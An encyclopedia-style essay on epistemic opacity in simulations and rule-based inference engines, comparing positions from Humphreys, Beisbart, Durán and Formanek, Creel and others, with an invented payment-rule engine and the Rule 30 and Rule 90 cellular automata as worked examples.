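# Epistemic opacity of fully specified computational processes

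## Explicit steps and the two kinds of transparency

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its relevant elements. Philosophers of science apply the term mostly to computer simulations, which may take billions of small steps to get from starting data to a result. The puzzling cases are those in which the rules are written down and anyone can inspect any step, yet no one can follow the whole process, vouch for it or predict its result. Programs that reason from explicit rules can be opaque in the same way. This matters for artificial intelligence because one proposal for making an AI system trustworthy is to build it from rules that people can read.

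### Simulations, inference engines and full specification

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works step by step to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. Weather models are one example. Programmers can solve the equations for moving air exactly only in special cases, so they divide the atmosphere into boxes and time into short intervals, and the program computes each box from the state of its surroundings a moment earlier. Other simulations use no physical equations. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model, squares of two colours are placed on a chessboard, and each follows a rule about how many similar neighbours it must have. Schelling found that even mild preferences led, after several rounds, to a fully segregated board, although segregation is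 not part of any rule.

An inference engine is a program that derives conclusions by applying explicit rules to stated facts. It works on statements, unlike a weather model, which works on numbers. In the simplest design, the program finds a rule whose conditions all hold, adds that rule's conclusion to the facts, and repeats until no rule can add anything new.

Either sort of process is fully specified when its rules, inputs and steps are all written down and open to inspection. A run is one execution from one starting state, and its trace is the record of its steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same algorithm can give different results in another programming language or on another computer. A full specification therefore has to cover the language and the computer as well as the rules. A fully specified process need not be an effective method, which Symons and Horner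 (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, define as a finite set of exact instructions that always finishes and always produces a correct answer. It may never finish or may give wrong answers, but its mistakes will be open to inspection.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, cite Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification, which traces opacity to corporate or state secrecy, to technical illiteracy, or to scale and complexity. Only the third source is at issue here. Disclosure can remove secrecy and teaching can remove illiteracy, but scale and complexity can prevent even a trained reader with access to the entire program from understanding it.

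### Any step, but not all of them

The philosopher Cyrille Imbert stated the central distinction in 2017, in a chapter of Magnani and Bertolotti's *Springer Handbook of Model-Based Science*. A process is globally opaque when no one can inspect and verify all its steps, and locally transparent when a person can inspect any one of them. A long simulation with a stored trace can be both, because a reader can redo the arithmetic at any step but there are too many steps to redo them all. Symons and Horner put the rate of arithmetic operations in modern computing at between 10<sup>9</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> per second. At the lower rate, a person who checked one operation per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years to check one second of computation.

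Local transparency is still useful because, as Imbert remarks, it can help people locate a fault by testing parts of the process and repeatedly dividing the search. Suppose a trace of a million steps ends in a wrong result. An engineer examines the state of the computation at the halfway point. If that state is correct, the fault lies in the later half, and if it is corrupt, the fault lies in the earlier half. Each check halves the number of steps that could contain the fault, so about twenty checks isolate one step, since 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million.

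The method depends on the engineer being able to tell a correct intermediate state from a corrupt one, which may be hard when the simulation is of something nobody has measured. It also begins only after someone notices a fault, so a wrong result that looks plausible would not prompt a search.

Not every program is locally transparent. Imbert notes that local transparency requires all details of the model and the algorithms to be transparent, but scientists rely heavily on libraries of ready-made code and sometimes on commercial packages whose inner workings they cannot see. Large simulations also draw on several disciplines, so each part may be clear to someone on the team even though no one understands all the parts thoroughly.

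### A payment engine

A small invented case makes it possible to count. A company's accounts department uses an inference engine with 500 if-then rules to settle whether to release a payment. For each invoice a clerk answers 40 yes/no questions, and the answers are the engine's input facts. Three of the rules read:

- **Rule 12.** If the invoice matches a purchase order and the goods have arrived, then the invoice is valid.
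- **Rule 87.** If the supplier's bank details have not changed in the last 30 days, then the account is safe.
- **Rule 311.** If the invoice is valid and the account is safe, then release the payment.

When an invoice matches a purchase order, the goods have arrived, and the supplier's bank details have not changed, the part of the trace that leads to the payment is short.

| Step | Rule | Facts that satisfy its conditions | New conclusion |
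|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Invoice matches order; goods have arrived | Invoice is valid |
| 2 | 87 | Bank details have not changed | Account is safe |
| 3 | 311 | Invoice is valid; account is safe | Release the payment |

Anyone who can read can check this in a minute or two. Every fact in the third column is either one of the clerk's answers or a conclusion from an earlier row. The engine adds conclusions but never withdraws them. If it stops without reaching "release", the company holds the payment.

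Forty yes/no answers allow 2<sup>40</sup> starting cases, or about 1.1 trillion. Going through them nonstop at one per second would take about 35,000 years. Some combinations will be impossible in practice, but excluding 99% of the cases would still leave about 350 years of work.

Symons and Horner published a similar count for ordinary software. Programs contain, on average, about one two-way branch in every ten lines, and each branch doubles the number of possible paths. A program of 1,000 lines therefore has 2<sup>100</sup> paths, or roughly 10<sup>30</sup>. Testing them all at one path per second would take about 10<sup>13</sup> lifetimes of the universe, which they put at ten billion years each. Most scientific software is much longer, at more than 50,000 lines. The count probably overstates how many paths a run can actually take, because it includes combinations of branches that no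 input would trigger. Excluding these would have to reduce the count drastically to make testing every path practical.

### Three things "global transparency" can mean

Whether the payment engine is globally transparent depends on what one wants to know. One might want a full survey of a run, which means checking every step in it. One might want to understand why, which means grasping how an outcome depends on its causes well enough to say what would change it. Or one might want knowledge of all runs, which means knowing that some stated property holds in every run the process can have. This working division, made for this text, builds on Imbert and on Beisbart's *Opacity thought through* (2021), though neither draws it in quite this form.

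Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* divides transparency into knowledge of the algorithm, knowledge of how the code implements it, and knowledge of the program as it ran on particular hardware and data. These are levels at which a system can be described, whereas the working division concerns what a person has found out about the whole system, so the two can be used together.

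A person can survey a full run of the payment engine. Each rule can add its conclusion only once, so no trace has more than 500 steps, and at a minute per step a clerk could check the longest possible one in a little over eight hours. A "hold" takes more effort to verify than a "release" because no step produces it. It follows when no further rule applies, so the clerk must also check that none of the 500 rules could still add anything. This is tedious but feasible, whereas a full run of a large simulation is too long for a person to check.

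Someone can check every step of a simulation without understanding why it produced its result. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked all the relevant details of a simulation's computations. She may know that a variable exceeded 1 at some step, and know all the values at the step before, without grasping which of those values were the reason. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one computation had gone differently. Following the philosopher Alison Hills, Beisbart takes understanding why to include the ability to infer how the outcome would change if its causes changed slightly, and which causes would explain a slightly different outcome.

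The payment engine has room for Susan's predicament. Suppose the supplier in the example is a government body, and that the engine also contains this rule:

- **Rule 402.** If the supplier is a government body, then the account is safe.

In the run above, rule 87 came first and established that the account was safe. Rule 402 would only have repeated that conclusion, so it does not appear in the trace. If the bank details had changed last week, rule 87 would not have applied, but rule 402 would have established that the account was safe and the company would still have paid. A clerk who had checked every step of the trace and found it correct would naturally, but wrongly, infer that the payment would not have gone out, because the trace shows only rule 87.

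A trace can also contain too much information. The engine may derive sixty conclusions about an invoice when only three bear on the payment. A clerk can work backwards from "release" to find those three and discard the rest. Imbert points out that irrelevant information is harder to identify in a simulation, because the computation uses every aspect of the model even though a particular feature of the outcome may depend on only a few of them.

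An obvious reply is that the clerk can change one answer and run the engine again. Forty reruns cover every change to a single answer, and they would finish almost at once. Beisbart considers the same reply for simulations and rejects it, largely because of the computing time required. One simulated month of a low-resolution version of HadCM3, a British climate model, took about four hours of processor time on one type of chip, so a scientist who needs many such runs to answer a what-if question cannot make the inference easily. That argument has little force against the payment engine, but it is still doubtful whether a clerk who looks up the answers understands anything or has only collected results. Imbert treats this as a matter of degree, measured by the computing that each what-if question takes, which seems a more useful way to describe the engine. Exploring single changes takes little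 computing, while exploring every combination of changes still requires all 2<sup>40</sup> cases.

Conversely, a person can understand a simulation without surveying every step. On Beisbart's account, a simulation would no longer be opaque to someone who could reliably infer the effects of changes by thinking about the model itself, even if that person could not follow the computations. Simple rules do not guarantee such understanding. Beisbart's example is John Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. A child can learn the rules, but it is still very difficult to understand how the outcomes arise.

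**Knowledge of all runs.** Suppose the company wants an assurance that it never sends a payment to recently changed bank details that nobody has confirmed. Rules 311 and 402 each look reasonable alone, but together they allow such a payment. Whoever wrote rule 402 presumably trusted government bodies not to commit fraud and forgot that other people can impersonate them. An auditor who surveyed the complete traces of 20,000 invoices would have covered at most one starting case in 55 million. If none of those invoices came from a government supplier with new, unconfirmed bank details, every trace would pass and the assurance would still be false.

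A person cannot try all the cases, but a computer testing a million per second would finish in about thirteen days. The company would then know whether its assurance held, even though nobody had surveyed a single run. If it did hold, people might still have no idea why. This method quickly becomes impractical as the engine grows. With 60 input facts instead of 40, the same computer would need more than 36,000 years.

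A single well-placed rule can sometimes settle every case at once, without checking each one. Engineers also use model checking, in which an algorithm tests whether a model of the program satisfies a set of formulas about how its states follow one another in time. Symons and Horner accept that this works where the software matches a well-behaved model, but they reply that much software does not, and that proving a match generally takes about as long as testing every path. This general claim concerns large programs as scientists actually find them, and it applies less to programs designed from the start to be checked. Symons and Horner themselves give the example of pacemakers, whose manufacturers typically design the software with very few paths because entering an untested one might fatally disturb the heartbeat.

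## Humphreys's argument and the dispute over what opacity is

Paul Humphreys set out epistemic opacity in his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*. Frigg and Reiss then argued in *The Philosophy of Simulation* that computer simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems, and Humphreys replied in 2009. Beisbart observes that philosophers have rarely denied that simulations are opaque. They disagree about what a person lacks when facing an opaque process, and therefore about whether a process is opaque when its every step is explicit.

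### Two definitions and four premises

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. In the weaker kind, a person does not know some of a process's relevant elements at a given time. This ignorance can be temporary. For example, a clerk who has not yet read the payment engine's trace may know all its steps by the end of the day. In the stronger kind, essential epistemic opacity, the person's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements.

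His argument that most simulations are opaque in the stronger sense comes down to four premises:

1. A simulation's output depends on a long chain of computations, which lead from an abstract model to the result.
2. These computations are the relevant elements of the process, so to know the process a person would have to examine and justify every one of them.
3. In most simulations the computations are so fast and so complex that no person or group can reproduce or understand them.
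4. The obstacle is the nature of human minds, which better training or more effort would not change.

The third premise has exceptions. Humphreys notes that people worked out the first versions of Schelling's segregation model and Conway's Game of Life by hand, but almost all simulations today are far beyond what people can work out that way. He also thinks the situation is new, because before the 1940s nobody could automate the steps from a theory to its applications so thoroughly that some of them became inaccessible to people. Large research teams also produce results that no single member fully understands, but he regards that as a different problem with different sources.

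Humphreys used slightly different wording in the 2004 book, where he called a simulation opaque because most of its steps are not open to direct inspection and verification. That description does not fit a simulation with a stored trace, since anyone can inspect any step they choose. The 2009 definition fits better, because it counts a process as opaque to anyone who does not know all the relevant elements together.

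In the book, Humphreys also argues that the need for speed is the root cause of all opacity in this area. If a computation were slowed down until a person could examine each step, he writes in a passage quoted in Durán's *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, the process would become transparent. Since people cannot do without that speed, he concludes that they must stop insisting on transparency in computational science.

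Creel objects that the real obstacle is a computation's length, not its speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for anyone to follow, but a person can read the log afterwards. A large program's log is too long to read in a lifetime, and slowing the computer down would not shorten it. She seems right. Speed matters only because it lets a computer produce so many steps.

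### What a person can do "in principle"

Humphreys rejects the reply that a person could check any simulation in principle, given enough time. He quotes the philosopher Manfred Stöckler, who wrote that people could in principle work out everything in a simulation without computers, and Frigg and Reiss, who imagine a future computer that calculates every state of a model instantly. He calls both suggestions fantasies. A forecast has to arrive before the event, so a weather model that took a million years to run would be useless.

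Humphreys considers arguments about what is possible in principle useful for showing that some knowledge is out of reach even for an ideal mind. He objects to those that credit people with abilities no human could have. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) quotes a later version of his point, in which he compares unlimited memory and unlimited computing speed to the ability to see atoms. Humans cannot have any of these, even in principle.

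Durán and Formanek show why the definition of essential opacity needs this restriction. If "impossible" meant logically impossible, no finite simulation would be essentially opaque, because a person could check a trillion steps without contradiction. They consider defining the limit by a person's essence, but because philosophers have disagreed about essences since Aristotle, they settle on a common-sense reading in which a person acts in finite time and space with finite mental capacities.

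This reading leaves the boundary vague, especially for groups. If a computer performs a billion operations per second, a thousand people who each checked one operation per second without sleep would need about twelve days to check one second of its computing, and about 114 years to check an hour. Most large simulations run for much longer than an hour, so they are far enough past the boundary that its exact location rarely matters in practice.

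### Is the problem new?

Frigg and Reiss separate two questions about a simulation's reliability. One is whether the computer's numbers are close enough to the true solution of the equations. This is a problem for mathematicians, who study such things as rounding errors. The other is whether the equations describe the real system correctly, which is just as much of a problem for a model solved with pencil and paper. They conclude that the difficulties specific to simulation are mostly mathematical or psychological.

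One of Frigg and Reiss's examples is a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. With the hinge locked, this is an ordinary pendulum whose equation physicists can solve with a formula, but they need numerical methods when the hinge is free. The symbols for angle, position and momentum mean the same in both cases. Frigg and Reiss argue that if a mathematician found a formula for the free hinge, nobody would have to rethink how the model relates to the world.

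Humphreys answers that the new formula would make a difference, because the route from the model to its application would no longer be opaque. In his view, Frigg and Reiss consider only what the symbols mean and overlook the work of applying the equations to an actual case. He points out that they do not mention opacity.

This answers the pendulum example well, since people with a formula can know things that people with only a table of computed values cannot. But it does not settle whether the problem is philosophically new. Humphreys admits that he can identify philosophical problems only by their resemblance to accepted ones, and he leaves readers to judge what counts as new.

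Frigg and Reiss accept that the Duhem problem's appearance inside modelling is new, a concession that helps Humphreys. The problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem, is that a test of several assumptions together does not show which of them is at fault. When a model with an exact solution disagrees with the data, scientists know that its assumptions are wrong, provided the algebra is correct. When a simulation disagrees, the fault may lie in the assumptions, the algorithm or both. Even a simulation that agrees with the data may contain two errors that cancel out. A person who could survey the whole run would at least know whether the calculation was to blame, so this new difficulty is partly a consequence of opacity.

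### Access and survey

Humphreys did not say exactly what makes an element "epistemically relevant", or what it takes to know one. Durán and Formanek rewrite his definition to supply both. They reason that a process with elements relevant to knowledge must be more than a series of physical events, and that it can serve as a justification, an argument from premises to a conclusion. Its relevant elements are the steps of that argument.

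They then replace "know" with two conditions. The person must have access to the steps, and lacks it if the computer discards them too quickly or if the person cannot remember them. The person must also be able to survey the steps by checking each one against the rules in a finite time, a condition they take from Thomas Tymoczko's work on mathematical proof. In their words, a process is opaque to someone who "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps.

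Read literally, the "and" in that phrase would make a simulation with a stored trace transparent, because anyone could access its steps, even though nobody could survey them all. Durán and Formanek cannot intend this, since they remark that a person with full access would probably still be unable to check everything. Failing either condition therefore has to be enough to make a process opaque. Every step of a fully specified process is already open to inspection, so its opacity depends only on whether anyone can survey all the steps.

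What counts as one step depends on what the person already knows. Durán and Formanek imagine someone who understands a computer's circuits and writes a machine-code program that only displays "hello world". This person can justify every step, so the program's execution is not opaque to them. They may also treat the operation of a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits, as a single step, because they already know how it works. Someone without that knowledge would have to examine the steps inside the circuit.

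On this definition, a run of the payment engine is not opaque to the clerk, who can check every step, but a long climate simulation is opaque to everyone. Durán and Formanek defend computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable process can justify belief even when nobody can follow it, so they do not conclude that scientists should disbelieve the simulation's results. Newman (2015), in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, disputes the diagnosis and attributes the opacity to poor software engineering.

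### Coarse steps and fine steps

Beisbart's first criticism of Humphreys concerns the difficulty of deciding how to divide a computation into elements. In one study, for example, scientists used the climate model HadCM3 to simulate 400 years of climate in half-hour steps. The whole run could count as one element, as four (one per century), or as about seven million (one per step). Each step contains many additions and multiplications.

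If the elements are centuries, there are only four, and a scientist can learn the outcome of each by reading the output, so the simulation is not opaque. If the elements are single additions, there are far too many to know, but probably not all of them are relevant. Humphreys himself writes that leaving out detail can increase understanding, and he compares simulations with scientific instruments, which people may be able to use without knowing exactly how they work. If most additions are irrelevant, a person could know all the relevant elements without knowing the additions, and again the simulation would not be opaque.

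Letting each person's interests decide what is relevant does not help, because a process would then no longer be opaque to anyone who did not care how it worked.

Beisbart accepts that Durán and Formanek escape this dilemma. They ask whether a person can check the steps for correctness, and nobody can, however the run is divided. If it is divided into four centuries, nobody can check even one without redoing all the arithmetic inside it. If it is divided into single additions, a person can check any one of them, but there are too many to check them all.

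The rules of an inference engine provide natural units, so choosing a level of detail is less difficult. Relevance is still a problem because many conclusions in a trace may not affect the payment.

### Susan and the limits of checking

One of Beisbart's two objections to Durán and Formanek's own definition is that it gives a new name to an old problem. Engineers call it verification when they show that a program solves its equations correctly. They have long known that they cannot do this by hand for a large simulation, so they test the program on cases with known solutions instead.

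Checking is also only one kind of access to a process. Beisbart's super-scientist, Susan, has checked every computation but may still have two gaps in her understanding. In his example, a variable rises above 1 because, one step earlier, it was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1, but she may not realise that these were the values that mattered. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong.

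The second gap is less convincing than the first. To check an arithmetical step, Susan has to do the arithmetic. If she can do that for every step of a long simulation, she can presumably work through a changed version in about the same time. Beisbart would reply that this takes an additional calculation, and that she can't get the answer from her knowledge of the original run alone. That is true, but it means she lacks the answer only because she has not yet done the work.

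The first gap remains even if she does the extra work. If she changes one value and the outcome changes, she has learned one fact about how the outcome depends on its causes. She would need many more such facts, or a general insight, to understand the dependence. A person can have a complete and correct record of a process without understanding how its outcome depends on its causes.

Beisbart argues that even if "opaque" is a technical term, Durán and Formanek should keep its definition reasonably close to the ordinary meaning, because writers will otherwise slip back into that meaning without noticing. He thinks Imbert did this when he counted the fact that a simulation may need experts from several fields as a kind of opacity, although that difficulty has nothing to do with the number of steps.

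### A sea-level rise of 0.44 metres

Beisbart uses a published result to explain what Susan lacks. In 2000 Gregory and Lowe reported that, in the climate model HadCM3, global average sea level rises by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Whether the real sea will rise by that much is a separate question. Opacity in Beisbart's sense concerns only why the model produced this result.

He describes three levels at which someone could explain it. A physical explanation would start from the state of the computer's hardware and apply the laws of electric circuits. A computational explanation would follow the algorithm through all its calculations. Both contain far too much detail for a person to know. The third explanation is about the model itself, and it has three parts:

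- the state of the model's atmosphere and ocean at the start
- the equations that govern how they change
- the assurance that the program solved those equations closely enough

Scientists know the first two because they chose them. The third takes verification, which is difficult, but Beisbart thinks they can often make a strong enough case. They then need only observe that the simulation gave 0.44 metres to know why the outcome arose, at least in the sense of having a correct explanation.

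This knowledge is very limited, because saying that the model started in a certain state, followed its equations, and was solved correctly by the computer would explain any outcome equally well. Someone who knew only this could not say whether clouds or ocean currents mattered more to the outcome.

Understanding why something happens takes more than knowing the explanation. Hills lists six abilities it requires. Four concern the actual case, such as following someone else's explanation or putting it in one's own words, and they add little once a person knows the explanation. The other two are more demanding because they involve slightly different cases. A person must be able to infer the outcome from changed causes, and the causes from a changed outcome.

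In the first direction, a scientist would have to say how far the sea would rise if the model represented clouds differently. In the second, they would have to say how to change the representation of clouds or the starting conditions to get a rise of 0.32 metres. Nobody can infer either answer from the equations, which have no exact solution, from the computations, which are too numerous, or from the hardware, which is too complicated. Beisbart concludes that scientists may know why the model gave 0.44 metres but can hardly understand why.

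They can change the cloud scheme and run the model again. At four hours of processor time per simulated month, the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 would take 5,280 hours, or 220 days. Faster machines reduce the wait, but the new runs can still show what happens under other settings without explaining why. In 2007 Collins and colleagues varied some of the same model's settings, including one that controls how substances spread through the ocean, and found only small changes in global temperature and in how efficiently the ocean took up heat. They wrote that the next stage would be to understand why.

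Beisbart also considers whether scientists might develop a feel for a model by running it many times and watching the results. He accepts that this helps, but the answers it gives are usually only qualitative, for example that rainfall increases when some setting goes up. Climate scientists often need numbers.

His own definition, which follows from the example, is that a use of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and to understand why the outcome arose. He assumes that these scientists built the set-up, and so know its details, and that they have used it for the first time. On this definition, opacity has degrees and can apply to laboratory experiments and machine learning as well as to simulations.

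The definition does not settle whether the knower is a person alone or a person with a computer. The payment engine is fairly opaque to a person alone, since few people could work out in their heads how 500 rules respond to a changed answer, but with a computer, forty almost instant reruns remove much of the difficulty. Beisbart recognises that some philosophers now treat people and their machines as a single knower, but he does not choose between the two views.

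### Reducing opacity by degrees

San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees under Humphreys's own definitions. A process can become less opaque to a person who learns more about it, and it can be less opaque to one person than to another. If the process is essentially opaque to someone, that person's abilities set a minimum level of opacity that learning cannot reduce.

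He illustrates this with a simple pendulum of length *L*, swinging through an angle θ under gravity *g*. Its equation of motion is

d²θ/dt² + (*g*/*L*) sin θ = 0

San Pedro treats this as an equation that needs numerical methods, and hence a simulation. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. A physicist who makes that replacement gets an equation with a simple solution,

θ(t) = θ<sub>0</sub> cos(√(*g*/*L*) t)

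where θ<sub>0</sub> is the angle at which the pendulum starts from rest. Anyone who can read this formula can answer what-if questions at once. A pendulum four times as long, for example, takes twice as long to swing. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge can reduce opacity and sometimes remove it completely, so that simulations are not opaque by necessity.

The replacement is accurate only for small angles. At 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the error in the sine is less than 0.2%, but at 1 radian, about 57 degrees, it is almost 19%. Mathematicians have also long had an exact solution to the full equation in terms of elliptic functions, which makes the example less clear-cut. Most people would find it much harder to work out what would happen under different conditions from that solution than from the simple one. This supports the idea that opacity comes in degrees, since having a formula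 does not by itself make a process transparent.

San Pedro considers the objection that a problem with an exact solution is no longer a computer simulation. His reply depends on a broad definition of simulation that includes choosing and simplifying the model. He also raises, but does not fully answer, the more serious objection that the opacity has only moved into the expert's judgement about when the simplification is safe. A student can check that judgement for the pendulum with a few lines of algebra, but the simplifications in a climate model are much harder to justify. In either case, the scientist has replaced the original simulation with an easier process, and the original is as hard to follow as before.

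Changes in working practice can also make a process more opaque. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) predicts that as organisations bring large language models into administration, design and production, the models will replace steps that people could previously survey.

### Opacity that does not come from the person

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limits of whoever is trying to understand them or respond to changes in those limits, so the limits cannot explain it. He contrasts this view with the usual explanations of opacity, which cite lack of skill, failure to follow good practice, or human nature.

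We can test this on a fully specified process. A reader who never forgot anything and could check 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second could survey an hour of computing at a billion operations per second in a few millionths of a second. The opacity of that run therefore comes from human limits, as Humphreys holds.

The result is different if she wants to know about every run. Symons and Horner's program of 1,000 lines has about 10<sup>30</sup> paths, and even at one path per step she would need about 40,000 years to try them all. A reader a million times faster would finish in about two weeks, so the difficulty depends on the reader's abilities as well as the program's size. A case would fully support Alvarado's thesis only if no reader, however fast, could overcome the difficulty.

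If the computer discards its intermediate values and nobody knows the inputs, the missing information prevents any reader from recovering the steps. But such a process is not fully specified. Alvarado's thesis therefore seems easiest to defend where the written record is incomplete. For a process with a complete record, it needs a further argument about what no reader could work out from the rules.

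### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel distinguishes between knowledge of the algorithm, the code and the run, which helps to identify what someone lacks when a process is opaque to them. She calls these kinds of knowledge functional, structural and run transparency, and argues that a person can have any one without the others.

A climate model's code, for instance, may contain many local fixes that programmers added only to make its parts work together. These fixes can change what the program computes, so someone who knows the official algorithm may not know the one that actually runs. Faults can also occur during a run. Cosmic rays sometimes flip stored bits in balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal this.

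Creel also disagrees with Humphreys about what step-by-step knowledge provides. He suggested that a model becomes transparent when people can break it into modules that are acceptable separately and together. Creel replies that almost any program breaks into functions or lines, and that tracing them does not show how they interact to produce the result. She adds that tracing one path from input to output is not enough, since the easiest path may end immediately in an error message. She asks for knowledge of how the parts are related, which would let a person predict how the program treats untried inputs.

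The payment engine supports her view. Anyone can learn its basic algorithm in a minute, and the trace gives the clerk nearly everything about a single run. But the clerk may not know how the 500 rules work together, such as how rules 311 and 402 combine to release a payment to a new, unconfirmed account.

### Which disagreements are verbal

The table applies each position to two explicit processes: one run of the payment engine, and one long climate simulation with every operation stored.

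| Position | Payment engine | Climate simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Humphreys | Opaque until the clerk has studied the run; not essentially opaque | Essentially opaque |
| Durán and Formanek | Not opaque, because the clerk can survey it | Opaque, because nobody can survey it |
| Beisbart | Opaque to some degree; much less so if the clerk may rerun it | Highly opaque |
| San Pedro | Opacity can fall to zero | Opacity can fall, but only to a minimum |
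| Creel | Run and basic algorithm transparent; interaction of the rules perhaps not | Stored operations help with the run, much less with the code or the algorithm |
| Alvarado | No opacity that would defeat every reader | Same answer, if the record is complete |

Durán and Formanek disagree with Beisbart about the payment engine mainly because they use the word "opaque" differently. Both sides can accept that the clerk has checked a run and may still not understand it. If they said "unsurveyable" and "hard to understand" instead of "opaque", most of the dispute would disappear. Whether opacity comes in degrees is also largely a verbal question because, as Beisbart points out, anyone can turn a graded notion into a yes-or-no one by choosing a threshold. Much of Humphreys's argument with Frigg and Reiss depends on what counts as new and as philosophical.

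Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same terms. Humphreys wrote in 2004 that a process would become transparent if people could examine each of its steps, but Creel and Beisbart deny this. Susan's first gap and the interaction of rules 311 and 402 suggest that Creel and Beisbart are right, if transparency includes understanding the process or predicting what it will do in other cases. Whether a person may use a computer to answer what-if questions also matters in practice, because it determines how much a clerk with the payment engine can find out in an afternoon.

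Humphreys's definitions apply to processes, and he insists that code in a file becomes a simulation only when it runs. They therefore do not cover what the code would do in runs that have not happened. A clerk could remove all the opacity, in his sense, from every payment the company has made and still not know whether the engine will one day send money to an impostor.

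## Mathematical results on when explicit rules can be predicted

People can predict what some processes will do from their written rules, without running them, but nobody knows how to do this for others. Cellular automata are useful for comparing the two kinds because their rules can be very short. In an elementary cellular automaton, every cell in a row is white (0) or black (1), and its next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of colours, so a table of eight lines specifies the rule completely, and there are 256 such tables.

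### Two eight-line rules

Rule 90 sets each new cell to left XOR right, where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Rule 30 sets it to left XOR (centre OR right), where OR gives 1 when at least one input is 1.

| Left, centre, right | New cell under Rule 90 | New cell under Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 |
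| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 |

The rules differ in only two lines. Each rule's name comes from reading its column of results downwards as a binary number, so 01011010 is 90 and 00011110 is 30.

From a single black cell, Rule 90 produces the rows 1, 101, 10001 and 1010101. These rows form Pascal's triangle with odd numbers in black, even numbers in white, and an extra white cell between neighbouring entries. Row *t* therefore contains the binomial coefficients C(*t*, *k*) modulo 2, for *k* from 0 to *t*. By a nineteenth-century theorem of Édouard Lucas, C(*t*, *k*) is odd exactly when every binary digit that is 1 in *k* is also 1 in *t*, which is quick to check.

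Row 1,048,576 is easy to work out this way. Its number is 2<sup>20</sup>, which in binary is a 1 followed by twenty zeros, so only *k* = 0 and *k* = *t* pass the test. The row therefore has two black cells, one at each end. The row before it has 1,048,576 black cells, because 1,048,575 in binary is twenty 1s and every *k* passes. Running the rule as far as row 1,048,576 would take about 1.1 trillion cell updates.

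What-if questions about Rule 90 are just as easy to answer. Changing the colour of one starting cell changes exactly those cells in any later row that would have been black if that cell had been the only black one at the start. A person can therefore understand Rule 90 in Beisbart's demanding sense without surveying a run.

Rule 30 starts out just as simply, and anyone can compute its first rows by hand:

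```
   1
  111
 11001
1101111
```

The middle cell of the third row, for example, has three black cells above it. Centre OR right is 1, left is 1, and 1 XOR 1 is 0, so the cell is white. But nobody has found a formula that gives a distant row of Rule 30, as Lucas's test does for Rule 90.

The OR makes the effect of any change depend on the surrounding cells. If the right-hand cell is already black, for example, changing the centre cell has no effect. The payment engine has a similar OR, since rule 87 and rule 402 each establish that the account is safe. When either one applies, the other makes no difference, which is why the trace misled the clerk.

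### The Rule 30 prizes

Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column of cells directly below the starting cell, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1:

- Does the column ever settle into a repeating pattern?
- Do black and white occur equally often in it, on average?
- Does computing its *n*th cell take at least an amount of work proportional to *n*?

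All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about unsolved problems. Das (2022), in *Rule 30*, offered a solution to the question about repetition, and *Rule 30 Resolved* (2026) claims a more general result. Specialists have not accepted either, and papers from September 2026 still treat the questions as unanswered.

One of those papers, *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026), settles a special case by proving that no column ever becomes permanently white or permanently black, whatever finite pattern of black cells the automaton starts from. The proof is by contradiction. If the centre column stayed white, the rule there would become 0 = left XOR (0 OR right), so the cells on either side of the centre would always match. Repeating this reasoning one column further out each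 time determines the whole left half of the starting row. If there is any black cell on the right, the left half must contain an endless alternation of black and white, which is impossible in a finite pattern. A similar argument rules out a centre column that stays black.

No such theorem holds for Rule 90, because the centre cell stays white for ever if only the two cells next to it start black.

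Condrey's result is knowledge of all runs, in the sense used earlier. It covers infinitely many starting patterns, and a reader can check the proof in an afternoon, although nobody knows what colour the centre cell is in row 10<sup>30</sup>. So a person may be able to prove something about every run of a process without being able to predict the details of any one run. The property is weak, however, and Condrey leaves open whether the column could eventually alternate between black and white or repeat with a longer period.

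Rule 30's pattern is more orderly near its edges than in its middle. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, showed that part of the starting row reappears on the right at each row whose number is a power of 2, so the pattern restarts locally. Diagonals parallel to the right edge repeat with periods that are powers of 2, but the periods grow quickly. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler reports that the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows. The centre column gets farther from the edges with every row, so these regularities have not helped anyone predict it.

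Researchers have also ruled out some very simple shortcuts, such as small finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and here it would read the binary digits of *n* and give the colour of the *n*th centre cell. Lucas's test for Rule 90 works much like this and needs only two states. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) uses the first 131,072 centre cells to prove that a machine for Rule 30 would need at least 8,191 states if it read the digits from the lowest upwards. This does not rule out a larger machine or a different kind of shortcut.

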